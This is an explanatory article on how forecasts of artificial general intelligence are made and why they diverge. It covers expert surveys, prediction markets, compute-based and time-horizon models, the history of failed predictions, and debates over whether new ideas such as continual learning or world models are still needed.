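# Technological Thresholds and Surprise Breakthroughs in AI Forecasting

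## What forecasts of machine intelligence predict and how they are made

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning an AI system that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions of AGI vary, and the forecast dates vary with them. Forecasters have never come close to agreeing. In 2009 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a self-improving machine within one to ten decades, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied that a few thousand years seemed more reasonable to him. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, retold the exchange in a 2013 essay on why AGI's arrival is so hard to predict.

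In December 2025, the forecaster Eli Lifland gave a 50% chance that by mid-2032 AI systems would be able to replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. He gave a 10% chance that this would happen by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until 2085 or longer. His figures come from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model of AI progress that its makers then adjusted using their judgement.

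Present systems may lack something the job requires. Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo named two candidates, continual learning (learning from experience after training ends) and data efficiency (learning from as few examples as a person needs). He didn't know how far researchers had got with either, though he thought it plausible that both were only a few years off. He also suspected that automating AI research might not need them, because companies could train much larger versions of today's systems on more varied tasks and learn from all the agents in use. The 2032 date therefore depends on researchers either solving these problems within about six years or reaching this milestone without solving them. Lifland himself worried about a shortage of training data, which the model left out. He moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly because of that omission and partly to allow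 for mistakes he assumed the model contained.

### What counts as machine intelligence

The AI Futures Project has mostly replaced the term AGI with narrower milestones like Lifland's, which is understandable because definitions of AGI differ. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses AGI for systems that can do most economically valuable work at human level or above. The panel survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) set a higher bar, which a system could reach years after meeting RAND's definition. The survey's definition requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times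 the cost of human labour.

In a series of surveys, the research group AI Impacts has asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. HLMI is the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They ran the survey in October 2023. The 1,714 answers about HLMI gave a combined 50% chance by 2047. Grace and colleagues also asked about "full automation of labour", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 774 answers to that question gave a combined 50% chance by 2116.

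The 69-year gap is hard to justify, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap, but they suggest some possible reasons. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The labour question followed others about particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher), and thinking about specific jobs may have made respondents more cautious. Some respondents may also have considered whether employers would actually adopt the machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility. Sarma and colleagues, whose text was mostly drafted by language models and then checked by people, make the same mistake when they describe the labour estimate as requiring economic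 deployment.

The gap between the dates for HLMI and full automation of labour also appears in other rounds of the survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that respondents in the 2016 round gave full automation a 50% chance of arriving within 122 years, and the two dates have been more than sixty years apart in every round since. The form of the question also affects the forecasts, even when the definition stays the same. In 2023, half the respondents named the years by which HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, while the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. The first group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, and the second group within 34.

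### How to read a forecast

Most of these forecasts spread probability over many years, and the forecaster reports a few percentiles. The 10th percentile is the year by which the forecaster sees a 10% chance that the predicted machine will exist. The 50th percentile, or median, is the year by which the chance is 50%. By the 90th percentile year the chance is 90%, which leaves a 10% chance that the machine arrives later or never.

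In a survey that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, the median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI were 2022, 2040 and 2075, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). Müller and Bostrom meant something weaker by HLMI than AI Impacts does: machines able to do most professions at least as well as a typical person. If 2022 passed without HLMI, that is only weak evidence against the forecast, because respondents had given that outcome a 90% chance. The first two dates are 18 years apart and the last two are 35 years apart, and the longer second gap leaves room for obstacles nobody has modelled. Lifland's forecast is far more lopsided, with gaps of 5 years and more than 52.

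Some forecasts are conditional, and quoting their dates without the condition makes the forecasters sound more confident than they were. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, polled in April and May 2026, gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that they do, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying the 80% chance by the 50% chance implied by the median year gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Without the condition, the chance reaches 50% only some years after 2050. These estimates are rough because they combine medians from separate sets of answers.

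Survey forecasts also depend on how the answers are combined. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three pairs of year and probability, then averaged the curves. The averaged curve crosses 50% in 2047, a year that no individual respondent need have named. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports wide disagreement in the raw answers. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years, but about 15 in every 100 gave 10% or less and another 15 gave 95% or more. Adamczewski advises against quoting the median year alone. He merged the task and occupation questions, used the median curve instead of the average, and got a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

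### The four main methods

Expert surveys collect forecasts from people who build or study AI. These people know the technology, and repeated surveys can show when they change their minds. But Grace and colleagues point out that they are not trained forecasters, and MIRI adds in its essay that expertise tends to fail where people get no feedback on their guesses, as is the case for anyone predicting when AGI will arrive. The results also depend on which experts answer. Staff at the companies building the technology tend to expect it sooner, and the AI Futures Project cites dates of 2027 and 2028 from Anthropic and OpenAI. Only 15% of the researchers contacted for the 2023 survey replied, although Grace and colleagues found no sign that this skewed the results much.

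Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold pool predictions from many volunteers and reward accuracy through scoring rules or a market. They respond to news faster than an annual survey can, and Sarma and colleagues credit them with a strong record on well-specified, short-range questions. They are less suited to forecasting AGI. Each question needs an outcome that somebody can verify, so platforms replace the broad idea with a narrower test, which a machine will probably pass sooner. In a real-money market, a bet on a distant year also ties up the bettor's cash. At the end of 2025, one combination of Metaculus and Manifold questions gave even odds of AGI by 2030, 17 years earlier than the 2023 survey's date for HLMI. Easier definitions and two more years of progress may both contribute to that difference, but the effects can't be separated using these numbers alone.

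In computation-based models, the forecaster estimates how much computation a human-level machine would need, usually by analogy with the brain, and projects when developers will have that much. In her 2020 "biological anchors" report, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain. She measured it in effective compute, which counts improvements in algorithms as additional computation. Her median date for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution was 2050. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and Sarma and colleagues warn that modest changes in such inputs can move the date by decades. Hardware alone may not be enough. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who based a 1993 forecast on hardware trends, conceded ten years later that the hardware might be ready before anyone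 had solved the software problem.

Benchmark extrapolation extends the trend in past test scores into the future, and no version of it can predict a breakthrough or a plateau. The AI Futures Project uses results from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and reports their time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. The modellers extend METR's trend and guess what horizon would amount to a fully automated coder. They lower the projection to account for slower future growth in money, chips and staff, and raise it to account for the help AI gives to AI research. They also allow for each doubling of the horizon to come more easily than the last, an assumption that greatly affects the forecast. When Kokotajlo replaced his accelerating curve with a steady exponential, his date for the automated coder became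 five years later, 2034. With the faster doubling time of recent data, the steady exponential gave 2030.

### Missing ideas and unknown thresholds

Two separate problems complicate all of these methods. The predicted result may require an idea that nobody has had yet, and nobody knows when someone will. Or it may depend on reaching a certain level of something, such as computation or time horizon, and that level is unknown.

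A breakthrough is a new idea or discovery that makes possible something that more work on existing methods would not have achieved in the same period. People disagree about whether AGI needs one or can be reached within the current paradigm. A paradigm is a family of methods that share a basic design, such as large language models trained on text and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for success. If the current paradigm falls short, the date of AGI depends on when somebody has the right idea, and even people close to a problem are bad at predicting that. MIRI's essay recounts that in the early 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert told an audience that probably all of them would live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that some would see Fermat's last theorem proved, and that none would see a proof that a certain number was transcendental. The transcendence proof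 came within a few years, Fermat's last theorem took until 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis was still unproved when the essay appeared in 2013.

A threshold is the level of some quantity at which a result begins to occur. Existing trends may reach it without any new idea, but the date can still be very uncertain. Kokotajlo wondered whether an automated coder would need a time horizon of one month, at 80% success, or one of a hundred years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR put the 80% horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026. At 2,000 working hours per year, a one-month horizon is about six doublings away and a hundred-year horizon about sixteen. If the horizon doubles every four months, the pace Kokotajlo saw in recent data, reaching one month takes about two years and reaching a hundred years takes more than five. At the older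 pace of seven months per doubling, they take a little over three years and a little over nine.

Computer chess was easier to forecast. Programs had improved steadily for two decades, and their play could be measured on the same scale as that of the human world champion, the level they had to reach. Forecasters who simply extended the trend, including Ray Kurzweil, got almost exactly the right year, 1997. MIRI's essay called for a comparable measure for AGI, one that rises predictably and has a known score that would guarantee AGI. Time horizons may rise predictably for a while, but the length that would guarantee AGI is still a guess.

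Both complications can make a forecast too early or too late. Suppose a forecaster assumes that AGI requires continual learning and that researchers will achieve continual learning by 2030. Her date for AGI will be too early if they still haven't achieved it in 2045, and too late if someone achieves it next year or if larger systems turn out not to need it. A forecaster who assumes that the necessary horizon is one month will be too early if it is actually a decade and too late if it is a week.

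New ideas can also lower the computing power a task requires. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue played chess at the level of the world champion using about 1.5 trillion instructions per second. Six years later a program called Deep Junior did the same with a hundredth of that, so a forecaster who had treated Deep Blue's speed as the minimum for championship chess would have set the threshold far too high.

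A discontinuity is progress that arrives far earlier than the previous trend implied. Forecasters measure it in years of progress gained at once. If the trend implied that a system would reach some score in 2040 and one reaches it in 2030, the discontinuity is ten years. Either a breakthrough or steady progress that crosses a threshold can produce a discontinuity.

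## Predicting effort and predicting ideas

Some technical progress follows from enough hard work and funding, and some needs an unexpected idea. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) call the first kind grind and the second insight, and apply the distinction to forecasts of AI.

People predict grind fairly well. Armstrong and Sotala point out that project managers can often estimate how long a project will take, as long as they aren't working on it themselves. Making a video game takes art, design and a lot of play-testing, yet games tend to ship late but seldom absurdly late, because studios have made games before and have some idea how long each part takes. Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is the extreme example. It follows a regular curve because the efforts of many thousands of engineers average out, even though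 nobody could predict what one of them will achieve in a year.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859, shows why insight is harder to predict than effort. Its age suggests that a proof probably isn't imminent, but a forecaster has little else to go on. A builder who has finished half the floors knows roughly how much work is left, whereas a mathematician's failed proofs reveal little about whether success is a week or a century away. A forecast should cover both possibilities, so its error bars must be much wider than those on a construction schedule.

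AI may be harder to forecast than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians know exactly what they're trying to prove, while nobody can yet say what AI's missing insight is about, if it needs one. Armstrong and Sotala allow that forecasting would be easier if any one of several ideas could lead to AI, but they want good grounds for believing that. AI might instead need several ideas together, in which case the date would depend on whichever came last.

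Grind forecasts are not more trustworthy by default. A forecaster who extends a hardware trend gets a narrow range of dates, but the range is justified only if she can show that hardware is all that's missing. If she is 90% sure that computers will reach a certain speed by 2035 and 60% sure that this speed is enough, she has a 54% chance of AI by 2035. To claim a higher chance, she has to estimate how likely it is that somebody will also have found the missing idea by then.

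Armstrong and Sotala thought that forecasters of whole brain emulation (scanning a human brain and simulating it on a computer) were among the few to make a convincing case that only sustained effort was still needed. In its 2013 essay, MIRI agreed that emulation might be largely an engineering problem, but cautioned that nobody had yet emulated even a simple worm and that emulating a human brain would need a lot of progress in neuroscience.

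### Ninety-five predictions

Armstrong and Sotala also studied past predictions about AI. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI) had searched the literature back to 1950 and collected 257 predictions, 95 of which said when AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to one year. For a range he used the midpoint, for a year given a 50% chance he used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median expert's date. When someone had predicted a machine slightly below or far above human level and gave no other date, he used that date without adjusting it. This makes the predictions easy to compare but discards the error bars, so a predictor who gave a cautious eighty-year range looks the same as one who was certain of the middle year.

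The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common, but many clustered around twenty years after the prediction was made. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 that they attributed to non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. One popular explanation is that a date about twenty years off makes the predictor's work seem important but won't embarrass him during his career. A rival theory, that people predict AI for the end of their own lives, fit the data poorly, since only 12 of the 55 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala could test fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

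The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each prediction was justified, and had read the entry "expert authority" as meaning that an expert made it. Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec therefore appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and blamed a miscommunication about what the data meant.

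Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them. He reports in Grace's post that 54% of predictions by AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, as did 47% of those by futurists, 27% of those by other AI researchers and 13% of those by everyone else. The cluster is strongest among people who had built careers around the arrival of AGI, though he called the data "incredibly sparse". The resemblance to failed predictions is also weak evidence, because the 15 failed predictions came from the same database as the rest, and a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had already passed, which rules out most of the long-range ones.

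### What the early optimists assumed

Several of the failed predictions came from the founders of AI, and people often cite their optimism as a reason to distrust any forecast of AGI. In a review for the funder Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser, who had also written MIRI's essay, went back to the original sources. He concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that later writers have exaggerated it (Muehlhauser 2016).

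Some of the early optimism about AI was real. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion in science in about 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, lengthening the wait from 16 years to 24. But when the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon famously claimed in 1960 that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years, he also gave a long list of jobs in which he expected people to keep an advantage. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, expected a machine to match an ordinary person by 1978 at the latest. Minsky denied having said so, and the article got other basic facts wrong, including Alan Turing's first name.

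In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, just over a quarter expected human-level machines within 20 years, while 42% expected to wait more than 50, and the second group was right. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one collection came from the first AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, and people questioned by a single interviewer. People in the same circle borrow each other's arguments, so similar dates from them are weaker evidence than similar dates from strangers.

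The optimists had a reason to think that AI mostly needed more work rather than new ideas. According to histories that Muehlhauser quotes, many early researchers believed that a few principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that they could isolate them in chess as easily as anywhere else. They also expected to find out how people think within a few years. On those assumptions, twenty years was a sensible estimate. Machines eventually beat the best human players, but chess didn't contain the general principles. By 1977 John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI project, was asking for "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins needed first. He thought it would take between five and 500 years, and a forecast that depends on new insights should be about that wide.

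### Brain-sized computers

Armstrong and Sotala note that experts often do better when they turn their criteria into an explicit model. A model also lets other people look for the assumption it depends on. In the first well-known models of AI's arrival, forecasters estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs, then extended the trend in computer speed to find the year when computers would match it. Moravec used this method in 1988 to predict that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010 and personal computers by 2030. In 1999 he changed his date to 2040. Kurzweil settled on 2029 the same year and has kept that date.

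Armstrong and Sotala call this type of argument "Moore's law hence AI". It leaves out the difficulty of writing the software, which Vinge later acknowledged was a problem with his own hardware forecast. Moravec and Kurzweil treated the software as grind that would be finished by the time the hardware was ready.

The AI Futures Project nonetheless judges the record of these forecasts surprisingly good compared with what most people of the time would probably have said. That is fair to Kurzweil, whose date is close to those of many current forecasters, but generous to Moravec's first attempt. Even if human-level AI arrives around 2029, that won't show that hardware was enough. Cheap computing also lets researchers try more ideas, which may be why the necessary ideas appeared on time. To rely on this, a forecaster would have to show how much computing it takes to find an idea, and an estimate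 of the brain's speed can't provide that.

### A steady rate for future ideas

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report did account for future ideas. She used biology to make several estimates of the computation needed to train transformative AI, then projected how fast developers would reach those levels through more spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms. She measured progress in effective compute, which let her combine future ideas and hardware in a single total.

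She based her rate for those ideas mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog post of February 2026, reprints her reasoning. Hernandez and Brown retrained six image-recognition programs released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the leading program of 2012. The most recent needed about 1/44 as much as AlexNet, so the requirement had halved roughly every 16 months.

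Cotra assumed slower progress for human-level AI than researchers had made on a narrow image test. Researchers could work directly on that test, but nobody could yet work directly on reducing the computation needed to train a human-level machine, and such a machine might need advances in vision, language and movement together. She assumed that efficiency would grow by about 30% a year, which would halve the computation needed every 32 months. She warned that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

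Later measurements by the research group Epoch AI put the growth at about 200% a year, a rate at which the computation needed for a given result halves in less than eight months. Astral Codex Ten attributes the underestimate to the choice of test, which was matching AlexNet's performance. Subsequent research found that the speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made most of the available gains, while much more remained to be found at the frontier. Because of this error and smaller ones in the same direction, Cotra's figures implied that effective compute would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it actually grew by a factor of 10.7.

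That difference compounds over time. Astral Codex Ten describes the gap in Cotra's forecast as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold. Constant growth of 3.6 times a year would close it in nearly 22 years, and 10.7 times a year would close it in less than 12. The choice of biological comparison matters less than one might expect, since a threshold a hundred times higher would add only about two years at the faster rate.

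The best-documented correction uses a successor to Cotra's model. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson added the help that AI systems would give to AI research. His version predicted AGI in 2040 or 2043 (summaries differ). In 2025 John Crox put Epoch's measurements into Davidson's model and got a date of about 2030. Astral Codex Ten attributes the whole change to faster growth, but Crox had also lowered the amount of computation required, after estimating how much AI research existing systems could already do. The corrected growth rates, of which algorithmic progress was the largest part, moved the date by only about six years, from 2040 to late 2034. They might have a larger effect in Cotra's model, which started from a later date.

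Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected at the time that a new paradigm would make Cotra's calculation irrelevant, because some inventions can't be expressed as a gain in efficiency. People could build aeroplanes by 1920, for example, but no gain in efficiency would have let them build one in 1900. Astral Codex Ten concludes that no such break had occurred by early 2026. Progress had been about as smooth as Cotra assumed, but much faster. The biggest departure was the invention around 2024 of ways to let models compute for longer before answering, which steepened the trend in time horizons but was probably too small to explain her error.

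That verdict is provisional, since AGI might still need an idea that nobody has had. Yudkowsky's conclusion also held up better than his reason for it. He argued that dates in the 2050s were too late because either deep learning would succeed sooner than Cotra thought or researchers would find something better in the meantime. Only one of these had to happen for his conclusion to hold, and deep learning did speed up.

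The researcher Marius Hobbhahn identified a separate fault two years after the report appeared. Cotra had entered algorithmic progress as a single fixed number instead of a range of possible rates that changed over time, so her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. A wide range for that number would have widened the whole forecast, and readers would have seen that the date depended heavily on the part she had studied least.

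### A guessed level for automated coding

The AI Futures Project's model of December 2025 replaced the comparison with the brain with a measurement of what AI systems can do. It has three stages. The first extends METR's time-horizon trend to a guessed level, which gives the date of the automated coder. The second estimates how long AI will take to match the best human researchers at research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. The third covers what happens once AI does all the research, when progress accelerates if research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, and slows down if it doesn't. The modellers run the whole calculation many times with different values, which gives a spread of dates and answers part of Hobbhahn's complaint about Cotra's fixed numbers.

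To extend the trend in the first stage, the modellers implicitly assume that new ideas will keep arriving at roughly the rate that produced it, and that a long enough horizon amounts to full automation of coding. Kokotajlo himself wondered whether they should treat each new paradigm as an event with some chance per year of changing the slope. The curve they used averages such events into the trend.

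A time horizon may also combine two abilities that improve at different speeds. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates programming tasks that are easy to check and need little new thinking from the rest. It predicts that by the end of 2026 AI systems will complete half of the first kind, even when they would take a person years or decades. If so, a horizon measured mostly on easily checked work could pass any level the modellers choose while systems still struggled with work that needs original ideas. This is possible because task length measures the amount of routine work, and even a ten-minute problem can need an original idea.

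The modellers have since accepted much of this criticism. In an August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project conceded that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to a fully automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. It now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo put the present factor at 2 and guessed that full automation corresponds to about 20. He assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. It would then grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which would put full automation in the spring of 2028.

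This target is easier to defend than a horizon of one month or a hundred years, but the starting point is harder to measure. A METR study found that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought those figures too low. Anthropic's staff estimated a factor of 4 in an internal survey. The August update also extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and all three methods give similar dates. That agreement is some reassurance against a badly chosen measure, but less than it seems, because the same few people chose the values for every method and admit they may have leaned towards confirming what they already believed. All three methods also extend trends from current systems. If full automation needs an idea from outside the current paradigm, all three dates will be too early.

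### When small ideas average out

Forecasters who extend these trends can reasonably argue that overall progress can be predictable even when individual insights are not. Moore's law depended on a long series of inventions, and its pace was predictable even though few people could have named the next one. Progress in algorithms can be predictable in the same way. Cotra cited evidence that, on fixed hardware, the time commercial software needed to solve a standard set of optimisation problems halved about every 13 months from 1996 to 2017. From 1988 to 2003, the computing time for a production-planning problem fell from 82 years to about one minute. MIRI reports that faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000, so algorithms alone roughly doubled the speed every year.

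If a field produces on average 100 useful ideas per decade, all of similar value and independent of one another, the number in any one decade will usually fall between about 90 and 110. If it produces one on average, the chance of getting none in a decade is about 37%. Overall progress is therefore predictable when it has many small sources, and AI research now has many people looking for small improvements. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that exponential growth in computing, investment and data will probably continue to 2030, although a fundamental change in how developers produce AI is one of the things that could break the trend.

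The averaging stops working when one idea produces a far larger improvement than the others. According to MIRI, a single breakthrough in 2012 made one method of checking mathematical proofs more efficient by 20 orders of magnitude, and nobody could have predicted that from the average of earlier improvements. The averaging also fails when the ideas aren't independent. If they all refine the same paradigm, they may run out at about the same time, and the curve will flatten after years of looking reliable.

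Progress is harder to forecast when it depends on a missing idea that nothing else can replace, because small improvements then don't add up to the result. Thousands of improvements to the steam engine would have made trains cheaper to run, but they would not have made a train fly. A rate of algorithmic progress describes how quickly people are reducing the compute needed for something they already know how to do. When nobody can do a task with any amount of compute, there is no earlier figure from which to measure a trend, and Cotra treated such breakthroughs separately from her steady rate.

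## Whether machine intelligence still needs an undiscovered idea

In 2025 and 2026, researchers who doubted that language models could lead to AGI mostly pointed to the same four weaknesses. Today's systems stop learning when training ends, need far more examples than people do, understand the physical world poorly, and struggle with problems unlike those they trained on.

### Who expects a new idea

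Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks language models are essentially a dead end. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said that companies had invested hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that these models would reach human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS". When Gamble interviewed him in *AI for the Real World*, he agreed that there was a market for language models but denied that they would lead to anything like human intelligence. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build an alternative, which Brown University takes as a sign that investors are starting to agree with him. That is weak evidence, because investors can back both approaches, and by LeCun's own estimate they have put far more into language models.

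In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave a 90% chance that AI needs a new paradigm and an 80% chance that it needs symbol manipulation, in which a program stores explicit statements and applies rules to them. The blogger Scott Alexander had given 60% and 34%. Marcus was writing about GPT-3, so his figures may not reflect what he thinks of current systems. But his definition of a paradigm shift is still useful. It covers any system in which a language model is only one component, working alongside a memory of written propositions that it can read and edit. Many current AI agents keep notes in files and write their own programs, so Marcus could fairly call them the hybrid he asked for, though others could describe them as language models that have learned to use a computer.

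Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, expects AGI to come from a different design than language models, one that learns roughly the way the human brain does. One of his reasons is that people invented language, mathematics and science with nobody to copy, whereas language models get much of their ability by imitating what people have written. Reinforcement learning weakens this contrast because it can reward a model for solutions that no person wrote down. But it works best where a computer can check the answer, and people invented science without such a checker.

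In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz (2026), Hassabis rejected LeCun's view that today's large models lead nowhere, and said he was sure they would be a key component of AGI. But he thought AGI may also need one or two more big breakthroughs, probably in continual learning, memory, or long-term reasoning and planning. When pressed, he leaned toward thinking that scaling up existing methods would fail, though he wasn't sure.

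Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away, but he defines it unusually strictly. His AGI must be able to do everything the best human minds have done, including producing a theory as original as general relativity, and must also have physical skills. RAND sets a much lower standard, defining AGI as human-level performance at most economically valuable work. A forecaster could therefore agree with Hassabis about what today's systems lack and still expect AGI in RAND's sense without any breakthrough.

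In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Daniel Kokotajlo saw "maybe a 30% or 40% chance" that the current paradigm would peter out over the next few years because of obstacles such as data efficiency and continual learning. He didn't go higher mainly because critics of deep learning had been wrong before. For a decade, he said, eminent experts had claimed that it couldn't do causal reasoning or lacked common sense, and within a few years AI systems were doing what the experts had ruled out. The critics' record deserves some weight, but people remember the failed claims more readily than the limitations that persisted. Continual learning, for example, was a known problem long before language models and is still one of the obstacles Kokotajlo named.

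Kokotajlo thought that even if the paradigm failed, there was a strong chance that researchers would overcome the obstacles within a decade, perhaps in 2030, 2033 or 2035. He gave only a 10% to 20% chance that AGI would take much longer than about ten years. At the midpoints of his ranges, the paradigm fails in 35 cases out of 100 and AGI takes much longer than a decade in 15, so researchers find a replacement fairly quickly in at least 20 of the 35 failures. He based this confidence on how often AI has changed, citing the arrival of language models, scaling laws and agents within a few years.

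He also complained that critics move the goalposts. When models that reason at length before answering began to solve problems that earlier models couldn't, some critics replied that this was a new paradigm and that they had only been talking about the old one. Kokotajlo had predicted the change himself. For a forecast, whether it counts as a new paradigm matters much less than whether the next necessary change will be as easy to find as the last few were. The answer may differ for each of the four weaknesses.

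### Learning after training ends

A language model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little after each batch of examples, and they stop changing when the developer releases the model. The model can still use new information in its context window, the text it can read at one time, but this doesn't change the weights, and the information is lost when the session ends unless something saves it. Continual learning would let the model keep changing as it worked, as a person does in a new job.

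The obvious solution, to keep training the model on whatever it encounters in use, tends to damage what the model learned before, because the same weights hold everything it knows. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. During ordinary training, developers limit the damage by mixing many kinds of examples. But a model in use gets new examples one at a time, often only once, and usually without feedback on whether it did well.

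Hassabis told Kantrowitz that nobody had solved the problem of getting a model to keep learning. He thought the best work so far was in games, where DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero kept building on what it already knew, but he wasn't sure those techniques would carry over to messier tasks. Most jobs, unlike games, don't produce a clear winner. Google had just released a feature that gives its model access to a user's personal data, which he called "baby steps" because he wanted the model itself to change over time.

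Existing systems may be able to manage without solving continual learning. Kokotajlo suggested to the AI Futures Project's readers that a huge collection of files, combined with regular weight updates by the developer, might make up for an agent's lack of it. Later experiments with puzzle games show that good notes help over short periods. Notes may not be enough over a year in a job, because much of what an experienced worker knows is skill that would be hard to write down. Regular weight updates might capture some of that skill, if developers can make them without causing the model to forget what it learned before.

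### Learning from little data

A system is data-efficient if it needs few examples to become good at something. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned the strategy game StarCraft II by imitating 971,000 games between people, then playing far more games against itself. Playing 971,000 ten-minute games would take a person more than 18 years without a break, yet people become strong players with much less practice. Standard training may be inherently wasteful, since it makes only a small adjustment for each batch of examples and has improved mostly by using more examples.

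In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, LeCun says that a four-year-old has taken in as much data through sight as the biggest language model has in training, and that blind children get theirs through touch. He uses this to argue that text alone can't produce human-level intelligence. But it also suggests that people don't learn from as little data as they seem to. A child hears far fewer words than a language model is trained on, but she comes to each new task with years of sensory experience. The fairest comparison may be between a person and a fully trained model on a task that is new to both.

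On that comparison the gap looks smaller, at least for puzzles. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on a set of visual puzzles, describes methods that learn only from the puzzle they are solving and can outperform models with extensive prior training. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on a competition using those puzzles, records competitive results from networks with only 7 million weights and no prior training. Both results involve small grids with exact answers, and neither shows that the same methods could learn accountancy from a few examples.

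Companies might also succeed without making AI more efficient. Kokotajlo compared current AI to the first aeroplanes, which used energy far less efficiently than birds but were still enormously useful because people could give them more fuel. A company might spend $10 billion to train a system for one kind of work if it could then run many copies. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) adds that systems may overcome a shortage of good data by generating their own through practice in simulations and in the real world. These solutions suit large, stable occupations. They would work less well for a job that few people do, or for one that changes every few months, because the data might be out of date before the training finished.

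### Modelling the physical world

A world model is an internal representation a system can use to predict what will happen next, including the results of its own actions. The version LeCun advocates would let a machine consider several possible futures, according to *From language models to world models*, an explainer from CNIL, the French data-protection authority. People do this when they carry a full cup through a crowded room.

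The way language models learn doesn't transfer easily to video. A language model predicts the next word or part of a word from a fixed list, so it can give every option a probability. The next frame of a video has far too many possibilities to list. Most of the detail in a frame is also unpredictable and irrelevant, like the exact movement of leaves behind a passing car. LeCun wants systems to learn directly from video, sound and other noisy signals, and to predict what matters in a scene without predicting every pixel.

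LeCun's main evidence is what machines still can't do. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports him saying that language models are essentially useless for video and industrial sensor data, and that this is why there are no household robots and no cars that can drive themselves anywhere. These failures show that something is missing, but not necessarily a world model. A household robot also needs affordable hands, and a self-driving car needs to be extremely reliable before anyone will allow it on every road.

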